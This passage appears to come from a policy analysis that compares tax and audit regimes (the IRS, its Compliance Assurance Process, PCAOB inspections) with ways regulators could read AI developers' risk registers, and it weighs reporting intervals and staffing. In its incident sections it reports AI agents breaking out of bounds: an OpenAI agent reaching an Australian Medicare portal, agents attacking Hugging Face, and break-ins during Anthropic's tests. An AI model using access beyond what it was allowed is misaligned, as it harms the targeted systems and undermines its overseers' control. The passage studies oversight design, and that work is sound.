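Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and computing power, so that a developer that avoids one may still cross the other. The two triggers for AI risks would work the same way. Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasons for any estimates or exemptions, and regulators to update the thresholds regularly. An AI risk law could also specify that practice runs count as tests and that a failure found by an outside tester goes on the list automatically.

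These precautions would protect the failed-test trigger better than the severity trigger. An auditor can compare a test report with computer logs, much as it can check a claim about computing power against bills. But if a developer decides that an attack is not credible, the auditor may have only the developer's reasoning to examine. The law could let the developer add its objections to an entry but not remove the entry because of those objections alone.

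A failed-test trigger could also penalize the most careful developers. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of failing a sound safeguard. A developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 10 percent for one that runs two. Casper and colleagues would let developers omit work done only to reduce risks when they total their computing, so that the rules do not discourage such work. An AI risk law could protect careful developers by setting a minimum number of tests for everyone and letting a developer close an entry after a larger retest shows that the safeguard works.

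## Whether periodic audits can keep pace with AI development

Even a complete list of known risks does little good if the regulator reads it after the harm is done. Tax authorities often read a company's papers years late and still collect what it owes, but an AI regulator would need to hear about the worst faults within days. It could still use a yearly audit to check that a developer's records are complete.

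### Why a tax authority can wait

A company files its income tax return once a year, after the year has ended. The sales, loans and takeovers in the return have already happened, so an auditor who arrives three years later examines the same transactions, even if staff have left and memories have faded.

The law also gives the tax authority plenty of time. Under the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code*, the IRS normally has three years after a company files its return to charge more tax. It has six years if the company left out income worth more than 25 percent of what it reported, and there is no time limit if the return was fraudulent or the company never filed one. The IRS and the company can extend the deadline by written agreement, but the IRS must tell the company that it has the right to refuse. If a company fails to disclose a listed transaction, the IRS has until at least a year after it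 receives the information to charge tax related to that transaction.

A company that loses the argument pays interest as well as tax. Suppose it owed $10 million for four years at an illustrative rate of 7 percent, compounded yearly:

$10 million × 1.07⁴ ≈ $13.1 million

The extra $3.1 million compensates the public for the wait.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013) that before the IRS introduced a faster process, it finished auditing the largest companies' returns about 50 months after filing, on average. Appeals usually took another two or three years. The GAO pointed out that the IRS could therefore take years to learn of a new kind of transaction.

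The IRS has used automated criteria to identify large companies for audit, starting with 2017 tax returns, but it still has a backlog. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) reports that the IRS closed 7,495 corporate audits in fiscal 2025, down from 9,695 in 2020, while the number in progress grew. Its examination and collection staff fell from 38,991 to 29,722. The IRS seems to have concentrated on companies with the most money at stake. Those with at least $20 billion in assets accounted for 281 of the closed audits but 72 percent of the extra tax that corporate auditors proposed.

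### Settling doubts before the return

The faster process is the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), which the IRS began as a pilot in 2005 and made permanent in 2011. A company in CAP tells the IRS about its completed transactions during the year, and they try to agree on the tax treatment before the company files its return. If they agree on everything, the IRS promises in writing to accept a return that follows the agreement, unless its later review finds something the company did not disclose.

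The IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) is the closest tax equivalent to letting a regulator read a risk register as the firm writes it. The application forms on the IRS's CAP page include an initial list of issues, so a company names some of its difficult tax questions when it applies.

The entry conditions keep out companies with a large backlog of disputes. Under the IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria*, an applicant needs at least $10 million in assets and its own audited accounts with a clean opinion. It cannot be involved in an investigation or lawsuit that would limit the IRS's access to its current tax records. A new applicant may have no more than three tax years open for examination, and the examiners must expect to finish them within 12 months. A returning company can generally have only one filed and one unfiled return open. Slow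 answers and failure to disclose an item that belongs on Schedule UTP count against a company.

CAP is still running. The IRS accepted applications for 2027 from 1 September to 30 October 2026 and planned to notify applicants in February 2027. *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period* announced no substantive changes to the conditions. Privately held companies have also been eligible since 2025. Morgan Lewis counts more than 100 participants and understands that IRS agents have been sending them significantly more document requests.

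CAP is limited evidence for AI. It shows that a regulator can review a cooperative firm's doubts during the year, but not that this uses fewer resources or would work with a reluctant firm. Companies volunteer for the program, and the IRS chose pilot participants with no history of aggressive tax positions. In 2013 the GAO found that the IRS could not show whether CAP saved any staff time, partly because its time records mixed CAP work with other work. Audit teams also struggled to resolve some complex issues before the deadline.

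The IRS also gives a lighter review to companies that have done well in CAP for at least a year. Doing the same in AI would be risky, because a developer's good record with one model is weak evidence that its safeguards will hold for a much more capable successor.

### How often inspectors check the auditors

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, also works on a yearly cycle. Under its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it inspects audit firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and usually at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors mostly review recently completed audits, choosing some at random and others based on risk.

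Only six audit firms are large enough for yearly PCAOB inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on their 2025 inspections. If inspectors found a serious fault in an audit that one of these firms finished in February 2025, the public would have waited 18 months to read about it.

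The results also show why a regulator should explain its findings. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20 percent of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives reasons to doubt that better auditing explains the whole drop, though it describes these suspicions as speculative. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. The PCAOB has been reconsidering its methods, and in August 2026 it published material it had discussed with outside advisers on changing its inspections and reports (PCAOB, 2026).

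### Models that change between reports

Unlike a tax return, which covers a year that is over, a register entry may describe a model that the developer has since retrained or replaced. Maheshwari and colleagues note that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

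A developer that reports quarterly could use a new model internally for six weeks before announcing it, all between two reports. For example, it could file a summary on 31 December, start using the model internally on 10 January and announce it on 21 February, more than a month before the next summary is due. A yearly audit could also miss the whole period of internal use, and staff might already be using the model's successor by the time the auditors arrived.

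Charnock and colleagues add that internal systems can change continuously through further training and new uses, so there may be no natural date for a report. If developers report only when they release a model, regulators may never hear about internal work that does not lead to a release.

Some of the damage from a late report would be permanent. For example, a developer cannot recover every copy of its model weights once they have been stolen.

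### Two delays in 2026

The delay in reporting an incident to the government includes the time a firm takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to report it. Access to the firm's risk register can shorten only the second.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. A regulator that read OpenAI's register every day in June and July would therefore have found no entry about the incident. From August, daily access might have alerted Australia a few weeks earlier, provided that staff entered the incident promptly and the regulator passed it on. Reading the register only at the end of each quarter would not have saved any time.

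A reporting deadline could have done as much as access to the register. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it, the report would have been due by 15 September at the latest. Neither measure would have helped OpenAI notice the incident sooner, because that required better monitoring of its agents. Access to the register might have helped earlier if the register already listed the weakness that let the agent reach the portal, because a regulator could then have pressed for a repair before June.

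Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The break-ins during its tests began in April, but it did not disclose them until 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the first. If staff recorded the first break-in at once, an inspector with continuous access to the register could have learned of it within days, and one who visited at the end of June could have done so about a month before the disclosure. If nobody at Anthropic noticed until July, access to the register would have given inspectors very little extra warning.

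Anthropic disclosed the incidents shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that it may not have looked for such incidents until then. In that case, a regulator would have done better to order every developer to search its old test logs. But an order sent only after the Hugging Face attack could have brought the disclosure forward by a couple of weeks at most. To find the break-ins in April or May, the regulator would have had to require regular log searches before anyone knew of a problem.

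### How often developers must report

Charnock and colleagues describe several of the reporting intervals in current laws and codes. The table adds the remaining deadlines and Anthropic's own schedule.

| Law or policy | What the developer reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
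| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | Within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | New or updated safety framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Public risk report | Every three to six months |

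The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than anything in the corporate tax cycle. But a serious weakness that has not yet caused an incident can go unreported until the next regular report. Access to the register would be most useful in these cases, because the firm knows about the weakness and there is still time to prevent harm.

If developers find weaknesses at random times during a reporting period, the average wait before a weakness is reported is half the period. That is about 45 days for a quarterly report and six months for a yearly list like those used in tax. Either could be too slow for a severe weakness that an attacker could exploit at any time.

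### Calendar, event-triggered and continuous access

A regulator could read the register on fixed dates, after particular events or at any time. Charnock and colleagues think a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce, while reports after significant changes would be more informative. But a developer has to notice a change and decide whether it is significant, and frequent changes could strain its staff or lead it to rush the reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If little has changed, the developer could mostly reaffirm its previous safety case.

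A combination of scheduled and event-triggered reviews would also suit access to the register. The regulator could read the whole register each quarter, and the relevant entries when an outside tester defeats a safeguard or the developer starts using a much more capable model internally. The quarterly reviews would limit how long a developer could hide a fault by deciding that nothing significant had happened.

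Inspectors with continuous access could read an entry the day a developer's staff wrote it, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. But AI inspectors would need to understand a constantly changing system, and staff might write less candidly.

Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much work their reports would require from developers, though they expect most of it to come at the start. The table gives a rough idea of the burden on a regulator. It assumes five developers and 44 working weeks a year, and all the workloads are invented.

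| Type of access | Assumed work | Full-time staff | Likely wait to see a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Four reviews a year at each developer, each taking six person-weeks | 2.7 | Up to about 90 days |
| Event-triggered | Eight events a year at each developer, each taking four person-weeks | 3.6 on average | Days, if the developer reports the event |
| Continuous | Two resident inspectors at each developer and four shared specialists | 14 | About a day |

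The average staffing for event-triggered access is misleading because several events may happen at once. If a new attack worked against all five developers and the regulator had two weeks to investigate, it would need ten people at the same time. Continuous access would occupy about a third of the 40 people who work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office. Even then, two inspectors per developer might be too few to follow a register with thousands of entries.

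Targeted questions can be slow too. According to the European Commission's dates, OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the questions it sent on 6 November 2026. A regulator that could open the relevant register entries directly would not have to wait for the companies to reply.

### Which parts of the audit cycle transfer

The yearly audit carries over best to AI as a test of whether the register is complete. An auditor could compare the register with a selection of logs, some chosen at random and others for their risk, as PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to inspect. This work does not have to be fast, because it checks whether the developer left things out. The findings would also help the regulator decide whether to trust the shorter reports it reads during the year.

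An AI law could also copy the long enforcement deadline in the American rule on listed transactions, keeping the time limit for penalties open until at least a year after the developer discloses a fault. A developer could not then escape a penalty by hiding the fault until the limit expired. For this to work, developers would have to keep old versions of their registers even after retiring the models described in them.

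Unlike a tax authority, an AI regulator should not wait until the year is over to collect reports. A developer should report a severe weakness within days of finding it, even if nobody has exploited it, and report less serious ones each quarter. The regulator would need staff ready to act on the urgent reports, or the short deadline would achieve little.

CAP's practice of settling doubts in advance would be valuable if it were compulsory and happened early enough. A regulator could review the register's open entries before a developer put a much more capable model into wide internal use, and any approval could lapse if the developer found a serious new fault. The review would have to fit the developer's timetable, which can be very short. Anthropic allowed 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal deployment, so a regulator would have needed to be familiar with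 the register before those 24 hours began.
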